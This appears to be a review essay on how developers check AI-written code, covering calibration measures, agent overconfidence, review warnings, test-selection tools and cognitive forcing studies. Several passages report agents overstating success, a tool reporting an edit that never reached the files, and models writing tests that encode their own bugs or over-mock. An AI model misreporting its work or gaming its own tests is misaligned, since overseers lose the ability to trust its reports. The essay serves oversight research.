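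Eighteen people, mostly students, did two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary completion tool that used the same model. Their code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 without it, or 31% fewer with HiLDe. With HiLDe they took longer to accept a suggestion (76 seconds compared with 36), as one would expect if they were considering the alternatives, but they didn't report a higher workload.

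HiLDe combines highlights, alternatives and explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the highlights contributed. The researchers also chose tasks where the model tended to write insecure code. Warnings would be justified less often in ordinary work, and people might start to ignore them.

Participants were about equally confident in their solutions with HiLDe (4.4 out of 5) and without it (4.5). The gap between confidence and correctness narrowed with HiLDe only because the code improved. Anaya González and colleagues nonetheless conclude that HiLDe gave people a more accurate sense of whether their code was correct. One loophole let a link inside a permitted folder lead to a file outside it. Nobody using HiLDe fully closed this loophole, but one person using the ordinary tool did after reading the documentation.

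### How to measure a model's confidence

Token probabilities are only one source of confidence estimates. A tool can also ask the model how sure it is, compare several attempts at the same code, or train a second program to predict errors from a model's internal activity. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, explain the usual measures for comparing such estimates:

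- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups the estimates by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. Zero is best.
- **AUROC** measures resolution. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.
- **The Brier skill score** measures the improvement over always stating the average. It equals 1 − B ÷ (r × (1 − r)), where B is the Brier score and r is the share of items that are correct. Zero means no improvement, and a negative score means the estimates are worse than the average alone.

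The earlier example of ten suggestions, six of them correct, shows how these measures can give different results. Developer A gave every suggestion a 60% chance of being correct, while Developer B gave the correct ones 90% and the wrong ones 70%.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer B | 0.34 | 1 | 0.16 |

A tool like Developer A would have a perfect ECE but be useless for choosing what to check. A tool like Developer B is easier to fix because researchers can use past results to make its estimates realistic.

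Gros and Devanbu applied these measures to functions written by GPT-4o and a smaller model. When a function failed its tests, they had stronger models look for the smallest repair and counted the lines changed by that repair as wrong. For GPT-4o's code, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.61 and a skill score of −0.34, so a tool would have done better by showing the average for every line. Asking a model to rate each line gave a better AUROC of 0.75, but the ratings needed rescaling before the skill score was positive. A detector based on a small second model reached an AUROC of 0.76 and a skill score of 0.17 without rescaling.

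The detector did much worse on functions from real GitHub projects when it was trained only on other kinds of problem. Its skill score on those functions was at most 0.08, even after rescaling. They were the most like professional work, so a tool would probably need to train on similar projects before its warnings were very useful.

### Can an agent tell when it has failed?

For a coding agent, it is often more useful to estimate whether the whole task succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to existing software. Another agent based on the same model then read the finished code, without seeing any test results, and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a second version, the researchers told this agent to look for bugs before estimating.

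| | Tasks solved | Average estimate | Average estimate after looking for bugs | AUROC | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The estimates were far too high and barely separated successes from failures. Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates fell about equally for right and wrong code, so the change didn't help in choosing what to check. The other two models' estimates fell more for wrong code, although with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

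The reason behind an estimate can be more useful than the number. In one task, an agent had to make a search return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the code an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer that looked for bugs gave it 25% because it found that another function would leave the identifier out of the response, a claim a developer could check in a minute.

*EET* (2026) reports better results. Models rated finished code from 0 to 100, and between 64% and 93% of the code rated above 90 passed its tests, depending on the agent and model. Only 9% to 14% of the code rated below 40 passed. The ratings do separate good code from bad, but the paper is generous in calling them reasonably well calibrated when a rating above 90 can mean a 64% chance of success. The results may be better partly because the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which is easier than SWE-bench Pro.

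Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, also used SWE-bench Verified, and found AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.83 for four models' stated confidence. They then gave each model a record of its past tasks and whether it had succeeded. For a new task, their method finds the 50 most similar past cases with a similar stated confidence, and calculates the model's success rate on them. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on tasks where it usually succeeds six times in ten, the calculated rate will be about 60%. The model also uses the past cases to make a new estimate, and the method averages the two numbers.

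This raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified. The gain was larger on short programming problems, from 0.59–0.79 to 0.83–0.89. But the grades in the record need to come from an independent source. When models graded their own past work, the record was less useful than one with no grades, because the models marked their confident mistakes as successes. A company could easily make a similar error by counting every merged change as a success, which would include changes with unnoticed defects.

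A tool with access to a model's internal activity may not need to ask the model how confident it is. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), confidence estimates based on one coding model's internal activity had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.84 on Bash, SQL and Python tasks, compared with 0.56 to 0.63 for rescaled token probabilities. Developers can't do this themselves with a closed model, but the company that runs it could.

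More capable models don't necessarily state their confidence more accurately. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models on questions that didn't involve writing code. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90–100% confidence in almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5's confidence varied somewhat more. The models were right far less often than their stated confidence implied. This is indirect evidence about code, where an agent can often run tests before it answers.

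A tool could also withhold code when confidence is low, as *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (2024) proposes. Some of the programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study said they would prefer this to code full of highlights. However, the tool will also hide some code that works. When Zhang and colleagues discarded the 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's short programs with the lowest confidence, the share of correct programs rose from about 85% to 90%. These figures imply that roughly a third of the discarded programs were correct. Withholding code makes more sense if the agent can try again than if the developer has to write the program by hand.

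All of these experiments tested the estimates without showing them to developers. They establish that a tool could give a useful warning, but not that the warning would lead developers to check the right code.

### Quality scores and usage statistics

Researchers have judged many proposed cues by whether people like them. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2024), Wang, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about what made them trust such tools. They then showed 12 other developers designs for quality indicators on individual suggestions, a dashboard of usage statistics, and controls for telling the tool what the developer wants. They consider all three promising, but they collected opinions and didn't test whether anyone made better decisions.

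A quality indicator can't be more accurate than the estimate behind it, and it also has to appear at the right level of detail. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' study, participants disliked a single score for a whole completion because it didn't help them find the error. Almost all of them rejected exact percentages for individual tokens, and many preferred darker and lighter shading. They were reacting to pictures of the designs and had not used them.

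Usage statistics could help developers estimate how often a tool's code is wrong, which they can't judge from one suggestion, but common statistics don't. For example, a dashboard might report that a developer accepted 80% of a tool's database code and 50% of its interface code. The developer may conclude that the database code is safer, when they may have missed more errors there because they know less about databases. A more useful dashboard would show how much accepted code later needed repair for each kind of task. It would still miss defects that nobody had found, and a single developer might need months to collect enough cases.

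Wang and colleagues' interviews support one part of the checking rule. Developers said their trust depended on the stakes and complexity of the task. That is sensible even if the tool is equally accurate on every task, because a higher L justifies checking at a lower p.

### Warnings in code review

AI tools can also warn developers during code review. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people with programming experience decided whether to accept nine code changes. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Some recommendations came without reasons, some with reasons, and some with reasons plus explanations attached to highlighted code.

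Trust was highest with the full explanations (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the recommendation alone), but agreement with the AI was highest with reasons only, at 89%. Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations may lead people to question the AI more. That would be an improvement if people questioned recommendations that were wrong, but the study measured agreement with the AI, not accuracy. Higher trust is not a good substitute for accuracy, since Kaufman and Murali found that poor explanations of assertions made people less accurate and more confident.

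Highlights may also irritate people in daily use. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes adding highlights to a working review tool to explain why a model had rated a change as risky. Of 55 pieces of feedback, 48 were negative. Reviewers complained about highlights on test files, automatically generated code and boilerplate. Some highlights may have marked code that had lowered the model's risk rating. People with complaints are more likely to send feedback, so these numbers don't show what share of reviewers disliked the highlights, but the complaints identify real faults.

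*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, which sorts the parts of an AI-written change by severity and suggests what to look for in each. The researchers tested it on about 300 real changes, about 70% of which contained a problem a reviewer had identified. They left out problems that nobody could see from the change alone, so the test provides little evidence about unstated requirements. They also evaluated only the tool's reviews, not the decisions of people who read them.

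The high share of problems also makes warnings more likely to be right. Suppose a tool flags 80% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones. If 70 of 100 changes are faulty, it flags 56 of them and 6 sound ones, so about 90% of its warnings are right. If only 5 are faulty, it flags 4 of them and 19 sound ones, so only 17% are right. If a developer's check finds half of all errors, that 17% is barely enough to justify spending five minutes on each warning. As agents improve, a warning system has to become more accurate to stay as useful.

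### Trust calibration for refactoring

Refactoring means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. Borg (2024), in *Trust Calibration in IDEs*, argues that the code editor is the best place to help developers form the right level of trust in AI refactoring. That level should differ between kinds of refactoring, since a tool may be reliable at one and poor at another. Borg warns that a tool's worst mistakes affect trust disproportionately, and that this effect can last through several later releases. Developers may therefore keep checking for errors that a newer version rarely makes.

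Borg proposes a better interface and automatic safeguards that reject doubtful changes before the developer sees them. In earlier tests by Borg's company, CodeScene, only 37% of language models' raw refactorings were correct. Suppose a safeguard receives 100 such attempts and lets through 35 of the 37 correct ones and 3 of the 63 wrong ones. The chance that a change the developer sees is wrong then falls from 63% to about 8%, so developers can reasonably trust the tool much more without getting better at judging code.

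Borg's position paper includes no user test. Borg plans A/B tests, which give users different versions of the interface and compare what they do. The number of accepted refactorings would be a natural measure, given the stated aim of widespread adoption, but it would also rise if the interface made people overconfident.

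## Which tools make generated code easier to check?

A warning shows a developer where to look, but the developer still has to check whether the code is wrong. Other tools make that check faster or more likely to find an error, so more checks are worth the time. They provide evidence about the code, such as the values it computes, its result on a well-chosen input, or a map of its parts. Evidence from running the program is more dependable than a model's description of it, because the description can contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

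### Run-time values beside the code

Live programming shows a program's values next to its lines of code and updates them whenever the code changes. Without it, a developer who wants to see an intermediate value has to add a print statement, run the program and match the output to the right line, then repeat this for the next suggestion.

Suppose a biologist wants the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a DNA string, with ties going to the pair that comes first in the alphabet. In "agagtctc", "ag" and "tc" both appear twice, so the answer should be "ag". If a function returns "tc", few people will count the pairs by hand and notice the mistake. An editor that shows the count for every pair makes the tie visible.

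In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave a similar task to 17 people, mostly students. Eight saw live values, and nine had to run the code themselves. Each person had five AI suggestions to choose from, and none were correct. In a second task, calculating statistics from a table, two of the five suggestions were correct.

Everyone with live values judged the suggestions successfully in both tasks. Without live values, three people submitted a wrong answer to the letter-pair task and didn't notice. One of them had never run the code. Another relied on a comment that described alphabetical tie-breaking, which the code didn't do. In the table task, three people ran out of time while comparing suggestions, including one who forgot which ones had looked good. Ferdowsi and colleagues count the wrong submissions as overreliance and the timeouts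 as underreliance. The second label doesn't quite fit, because the people who ran out of time hadn't rejected a correct suggestion.

The difference between the groups could be due to chance. If three of the 17 people would have failed a task with or without live values, all three would end up in the group without them about one time in eight. People with live values reported a lower workload on the table task but not on the letter-pair task, and the groups' confidence didn't differ significantly.

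Five of the eight people with live values spotted the problem in the intermediate values, where it was visible only because the researchers had also supplied an input that contained a tie. Choosing a revealing input was the hard part in *Looks Fine to Me*, and live values don't help with that. They also work best for small programs, since a feature that spans twenty files produces too many values to look through.

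### One test that separates two functions

TiCoder, introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), chooses test inputs for the developer. A language model writes several candidate functions and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It then shows the developer the test that splits the candidates most evenly, asks whether the expected result is right, and discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.

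Suppose the model writes this function to merge room bookings:

```python
def merge(bookings):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function takes the bookings in order of start time. If a booking starts before the last block ends, the function extends that block, and otherwise it starts a new one. A second candidate is identical except that it has `<=` instead of `<`, so it also merges bookings that only touch. TiCoder scores each test by dividing the smaller group of candidates (those that pass or those that fail) by the larger:

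| Proposed test | Candidate with `<` | Candidate with `<=` | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:30 and 10:00–11:00 become 9:00–11:00 | Passes | Passes | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 become 9:00–11:00 | Fails | Passes | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |

The developer therefore sees the second test. Approving it removes the candidate with `<`, and rejecting it removes the one with `<=`. Either way, the developer decides how to handle touching bookings without having to think of the question. An approved test also stays with the code and can catch later mistakes.

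However, TiCoder finds an ambiguity only when its candidates disagree on it. If both had used `<`, both would have failed the second test. The test would then have scored 0, so its score would not have led TiCoder to show it.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder with 15 people in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. In each of three tasks, participants had to find the one correct function among five. They succeeded 40% of the time with a plain list and 84% when they first judged two proposed tests. Judging the tests also lowered their reported workload from 45 to 28 out of 100, and they took no longer overall. In another version, where they had to supply the expected result themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not reliably better than with the plain list.

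Supplying a test's result is harder than approving a proposed one. In one test, the function had to find the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer of 0 approved it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard every correct function. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a 3 if the model had proposed it. Participants did reject a wrong proposal in another task, but in Kaufman and Murali's study, people accepted about half of the incorrect assertions.

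The conditions favoured TiCoder because the list always contained a correct function and the researchers had chosen tests that would remove some of the wrong ones. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes the participants as professional developers, but most were PhD students. In a larger evaluation with simulated users, whose answers came from a correct solution, TiCoder raised the share of tasks with a correct first suggestion by about 46 percentage points within five questions. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a real user may find the same questions ambiguous.

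TiCoder works on single functions. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to agents that change a whole project. The developer enters a goal, and Aporia asks yes/no questions about the design before the agent writes the feature. For the cancellation feature, it might ask whether an administrator can cancel someone else's booking. Aporia adds each answer to a list that the developer can edit, and writes a set of tests for that answer. It shows five questions at a time because more than that overwhelmed people in early trials.

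In a study with 14 programmers, participants' understanding of the new feature matched the code more closely with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent. However, Aporia relies on a model to generate its questions, whereas TiCoder finds them by comparing how candidate programs behave. If the model generates no question about a cancellation deadline, the developer has to add that decision to the list. The model also translates each answer into tests, so a developer who approves an answer without reading the tests can't be sure the tests match it.

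### A map of the program

A change can be correct on its own and still break another part of the program. For example, one agent might keep cancelled bookings in the database while another counts them as room use. To catch this, a developer has to know how the parts relate.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) puts a graph of the program next to the chat with the agent. Each box represents something the program does rather than a file, and labelled arrows show how the parts work together. A box blinks while the agent works on that part and stays highlighted if the agent changed it. The developer can open a box for details or use it to request a change. In the booking system, an arrow between cancellations and the room-use report would show the developer that changing one may affect the other.

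Sixteen developers used the same agent to make three successive additions to a text-formatting library. Half had the graph and half had only the chat. They then answered questions about the program, and an AI model graded their answers. The table gives median scores and Cliff's delta. To calculate Cliff's delta, every graph user is paired with every chat user, and the share of pairs in which the chat user scored higher is subtracted from the share in which the graph user did.

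| Measure | Graph | Chat only | Cliff's delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the features they added, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.03 (−0.49 to +0.53) |
| Points for relationships between parts, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 | +0.45 (−0.15 to +0.81) |
| Points for exact code locations, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.45 (−0.80 to +0.12) |
| Extra minutes per later task, compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 | −0.80 (−0.95 to −0.37) |

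Overall comprehension was low and about equal in both groups, but the interval is compatible with a large benefit or a large loss, so the study doesn't establish that the groups were equal. The graph users seem to have learned more about relationships and less about locations, though these intervals are also so wide that the graph could have had no effect on either, or the opposite effect. If this difference is real, it would be a good trade, since a developer can search for a location but may have to read several files to work out a relationship.

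Participants could look at their own interface during the test, so graph users may have read the relationships off the graph instead of remembering them. This matters little if developers always have an accurate graph in front of them. However, a language model draws the graph, and it could draw a misleading arrow if it analyzes the code incorrectly.

The clearest result is that chat users slowed down on the later tasks, while graph users kept roughly the same speed. Chou and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and examined many measures, so the result needs to be replicated.

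Graph users reported slightly higher mental demand (a median of 2.0 out of 6, compared with 1.5) and lower trust in the agent (17 out of 20, compared with 18). Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, and because every participant's code passed the required tests in every task, there was little chance to see whether distrust helped anyone catch an error. All eight graph users admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. They used the graph mostly to browse, and made 43 of their 47 requests through the chat. Several wanted line-by-line comparisons of the changes or independent tests before they would rely on the agent's work.

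### Stepping through an agent's run

The graph shows where an agent changed the program but not how it arrived at the change, which a developer usually has to work out from a long log. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts the debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and run it one step at a time. A developer can pause an agent before or after an action, edit the prompt or command, and continue. The tool also saves every intermediate version of the code and summarizes each step in one sentence.

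Hutter and Pradel gave 12 computer science students and PhD candidates recordings of agents' runs. Participants using AgentStepper scored about the same on questions about a run as those using ordinary logs (67% compared with 64%). In two other tasks, participants had to find out why an agent had failed. Those using AgentStepper succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for those using logs, and reported much less frustration.

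In each of the two tasks, three of five people succeeded with AgentStepper and one of six with the logs. Hutter and Pradel describe the difference as statistically significant for each task, but the samples are too small to support that. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large in AgentStepper's favour would still occur about one time in five.

In one of the failures, the agent's editing tool reported a change that never reached the files. People could see this by comparing the report with the saved versions of the code, and a developer who relies on an agent's summary could make the same comparison. However, both faults were in the software that runs the agent, and AgentStepper is for people who build agents. The experiment doesn't show whether stepping through a run helps developers find errors in the code an agent writes.

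### What reviewers accept as evidence

Someone who reviews a pull request usually hasn't seen the agent's run at all and has to judge the evidence that comes with the change. Rahman and colleagues asked the practitioners in their survey the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI:

| What respondents said | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often convinces them to approve | 41% | 24% |
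| They run or inspect tests to check complicated logic | 52% | 65% |
| Unclear ownership makes them stop and ask for more information | 15% | 29% |
| A summary of what AI wrote and what a person edited would help most | 12% | 36% |
| A statement that someone can explain and maintain the change would help most | 16% | 34% |

Respondents could choose more than one answer to every question except the first.

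Reviewers reported using tests more for AI-written changes but being less willing to treat tests as a reason to approve those changes. These answers are compatible because a test can help a reviewer investigate a change and still be a poor reason to approve it, for example if it never exercises the risky behaviour. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 16% mentioned weak or misleading evidence, including tests, and 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as unwritten business rules.

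The interest in ownership also goes beyond wanting a name to contact. Only about 13% of respondents wanted a named maintenance owner, whether a person or an AI had written the change. They more often wanted someone who could explain the code when an AI had written it, such as a person who could answer "Why do cancelled bookings stay in the database?" without asking the agent. But these are stated preferences, and nobody has tested whether a statement of ownership helps reviewers catch defects. A developer could also sign one without having read the code.

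### When reading all the code is unrealistic

When reviewers make their demands, they assume that somebody can read and explain the code. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a system for which this assumption was unrealistic. A healthcare practice used it for scheduling, payroll and note-taking. Its operator, who had no formal training in software engineering, built it with coding agents.

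She kept control of the decisions that had lasting effects. She approved the approach to each feature before an agent wrote it, tried the result on a private copy of the system, and decided whether to release it. She also chose which lessons the agents could carry into later sessions. A separate agent reviewed each change without access to the first agent's conversation, and no coding agent could reach the real data.

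This worked well for behaviour she could see, such as whether a page did what she wanted, but less well for hidden properties. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks fail to run and 88 of the rest pass, this method gives a pass rate of 98%, although only 88 of the 100 checks passed. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the system.

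The operator responded by testing the checks. She had the agents recreate a failure on purpose and confirmed that the relevant check caught it. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. The system's checks eventually addressed 69 of 84 items drawn from published security guidance, although that count may include items whose checks don't work.

Ferris and Bonilla relied on two interviews and six months of project records and had no comparison system, so they can't say whether the software was safe or whether the process reduced defects. The case is most useful as a record of how automated checks can mislead the person who depends on them. More checks would not have solved the problem unless someone also knew what each one had tested.

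### The argument for replacing human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should replace mandatory human inspection of most changes, partly because human review is weak. Research at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the purpose of a change, and seldom catch deep errors in logic. Agents make this worse by producing more code than reviewers have time to read. Reviewers then approve changes because the code looks plausible and the tests pass, and the organization wrongly believes that someone has checked the code.

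An agent can read the changed files together with the tests and project history, run the code and try a repair. It can do this for every change without fatigue. Reviewing takes developers at large organizations 10% to 15% of their working hours, and changes can wait days for approval. Agents are the better choice if they outperform the hurried review that a change would otherwise get. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable. Reviewing agents should also be able to report uncertainty, and several independent ones should have to agree before a change is merged.

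The case against relying on human review is strong, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to fix most silent defects even in single functions. But Monperrus ran no experiment comparing human and agent reviewers on the same changes, and much of the evidence concerns agents' ability to write code rather than review it. Agents' output also varies from run to run, although the paper calls their reviews "deterministic".

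The hardest problem is deciding which changes a person needs to see. Monperrus makes an exception for changes that depend on requirements no agent has access to. The choice between `<` and `<=` in the booking function is one of these, but it looks routine. An agent would have to detect the missing requirement before it could flag the change for a person, and an agent that detected it could have asked about it instead. Agents may therefore replace people at finding coding errors well before they can replace them at deciding what the software should do. People can make many of those decisions without reading code, by answering TiCoder's questions or by trying a feature before its release, as the healthcare operator did.

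Monperrus also acknowledges that a model reviewing code may miss the same kinds of security flaw it tends to introduce when writing code, and proposes using specialized security models. The healthcare system had a similar weakness because its coding and reviewing agents used models from the same family.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Generated tests can share the code's mistakes too. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that back-to-back bookings should stay separate. It uses `<` in the function, then writes a test that expects 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 to remain two blocks. The test passes, and to a reviewer it looks like independent evidence that the function is right.

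*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) tested five language models on short programming tasks and kept faulty solutions that were hard to detect. Tests that the models wrote before any code exposed 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no difference. The tasks were small, most of the models were smaller and cheaper than the best available, and easy faults were left out, so neither percentage applies to generated tests in general. The comparison still suggests that a model writes less useful tests once it has seen the code. Even tests written first aren't fully independent of the code, because a model can misread the request both times.

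*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a Java program in which a faulty comparison treated two pieces of text as different because they were stored in different types of object. The model treated this bug as intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it.

Common measures of test quality, such as coverage (the share of the code that the tests run), don't reveal the problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with the wrong expectation still passes on the faulty code and covers it, so it looks like a good test. Such a test can also keep the mistake in the code, because a developer who later changes `<` to `<=` will see the test fail and may conclude that the change was wrong.

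Tests can also replace the parts of a program most likely to cause trouble. These replacements, called mocks, stand in for real components such as an email service. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks when they changed a project. A test of the cancellation feature that uses a mock can confirm that the code tried to send three emails, but not that the real service would accept the request.

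The healthcare operator's method of breaking the code on purpose would catch a test that checks nothing, but not one with the wrong expectation about touching bookings. Changing `<` to `<=` makes that test fail, so the test appears to work, even though the changed code does what the office wants. Someone who knows how the office uses its rooms has to check the expected result to find the mistake.

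## Does it help to make developers pause and reflect?

A developer who feels sure about some code has little reason to write another test or study a map of the program. Cognitive forcing designs address this by making people think before they see or accept a machine's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and planned pauses interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on a diagnosis too quickly.

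### Making people wait, ask or answer first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice about food, not code. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to replace.

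Each participant worked with two of several designs. In one forcing design, people chose an answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change theirs. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In a third, the advice stayed hidden until they clicked a button. Other designs showed the advice immediately or gave none. The table shows how well people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
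|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI's advice was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Accuracy across all questions hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing, so forcing may also have led them to reject some good advice.

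If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would lower overall accuracy with a better AI, by almost four points if the AI was right 95% of the time. Forcing could still be worthwhile for code, because a developer might lose a day by accepting a bad function but only ten minutes by rejecting a good one.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people disliked the designs that worked best, but the evidence is indirect. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex, but didn't like or trust them significantly less. The three forcing designs also didn't differ reliably in their effects or ratings, so the results can't be used to rank them by effectiveness or popularity. The claim rests on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. The extra effort may have annoyed the people it helped, but people who distrusted the AI for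 other reasons would also tend to rate the design lower and catch more of the AI's mistakes.

The dislike of the forcing designs was clearer among people who said they enjoy hard thinking. They rated these designs 3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for immediate advice, even though the share of wrong advice they followed fell from 77% to 57% with forcing. The other participants liked both kinds of design about equally. The share of wrong advice they followed fell less, from 50% to 37%, and that drop could be due to chance.

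These designs don't transfer easily to programming. Asking developers to write a function before they see the tool's version would defeat the purpose of the tool. Agents already make developers wait, but waiting helps only if they use the time to think about the answer, and many turn to other work. A less demanding option is to ask developers for a small part of the answer, such as the next step or the value of a variable.

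### Seven exercises with generated code

In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed seven exercises to make students pause and reflect. A student had to finish the exercise before using the AI-generated code.

| Exercise | What the student did | One student's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Guided-Write-Over | Typed over the code, with explanations alongside | "extremely annoying" |
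| Solve-Code-Puzzle | Put scrambled lines in order | "mentally exhausting" |
| Verify-and-Review | Found and fixed three or four planted errors | The hints became "straight-up corrections" |
| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | Turned a plain-language outline into code | "just following instructions" |
| Explain-before-Usage | Answered questions about parts of the code | It explored only "surface level knowledge" |
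| Lead-and-Reveal | Answered a question about each step to reveal the next line | "constantly guessing what the AI was doing" |
| Trace-and-Predict | Stepped through the code and predicted values | "strenuous" |

In the first study, 82 students from a data structures course did four tasks. Each student either used one of the exercises or received the code with no exercise. They then did two similar tasks without AI. Students who had received the code directly averaged 31.5% on these, compared with 58.3% after Lead-and-Reveal, 54.1% after the puzzle and 54.1% after Trace-and-Predict. These gaps are large, but each group had only 10 or 11 students, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

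A second study didn't confirm the advantage. Forty-two students each used revised versions of Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict, and also received code with no exercise. They later averaged 55.0% on the topic they had practised with Lead-and-Reveal, 64.3% with Trace-and-Predict and 57.6% with no exercise. Again, these differences could be due to chance, so neither study shows that any of the exercises improves later performance.

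Kazemitabaar and colleagues report that Lead-and-Reveal gave students a more accurate view of their own ability. After practising, students rated how confident they were that they could write similar code alone. The correlation between this rating and their later score was 0.26 with Lead-and-Reveal, 0.16 with no exercise and 0.15 with Trace-and-Predict. Only the Lead-and-Reveal correlation was statistically significant.

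The gap between 0.26 and 0.16 is weak evidence of a benefit, because it could easily arise by chance in a study this small. The reported p-value of 0.017 for the 0.26 correlation also fits counting each student's two test tasks as separate results, for a total of 84. With 42 independent students, the p-value would be about 0.10. Even a real improvement would mean only that more confident students tended to do better, not that each student knew which code to doubt.

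The generated code was always correct before any errors were planted, so the studies don't show whether the exercises help people catch a tool's mistakes. They do suggest that an exercise could backfire. In the first study, students ran the finished code an average of 3.9 times with no exercise and 0.6 times after Trace-and-Predict. Students who had traced the code had already seen its output for one input, so running it again may have seemed pointless. If the code had contained a silent defect that this input didn't expose, the exercise might have replaced a more useful check.

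### Wrong suggestions as attention checks

Researchers can also plant errors to measure whether people are paying attention. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) introduces Clover, a completion tool that suggests one line of code at a time. Fifty-five students in a Java course used it for up to an hour on one exercise. Without warning, Clover sometimes suggested a line that didn't fit what they were doing, such as one that decreased a counter when they needed to increase it. Students failed this attention check if they accepted the line without immediately changing or deleting it.

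Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more of these checks (a correlation of 0.73). But this correlation would arise even if nobody read the suggestions. Someone who accepts 80% of suggestions at random will accept about four times as many wrong ones as someone who accepts 20% at random.

To measure judgement, researchers need to compare how often each student accepts planted and ordinary suggestions. A student who accepts 10% of planted suggestions can tell the two kinds apart if they accept 60% of ordinary ones, but may be ignoring the tool if they accept only 10% of those too.

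Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail slightly fewer checks (a correlation of −0.26). The number of failed checks was only weakly related to how many of the exercise's tests a student's program passed (−0.17), perhaps because students could repair a bad line later. Spotting a wrong line also doesn't mean a student can solve the problem.

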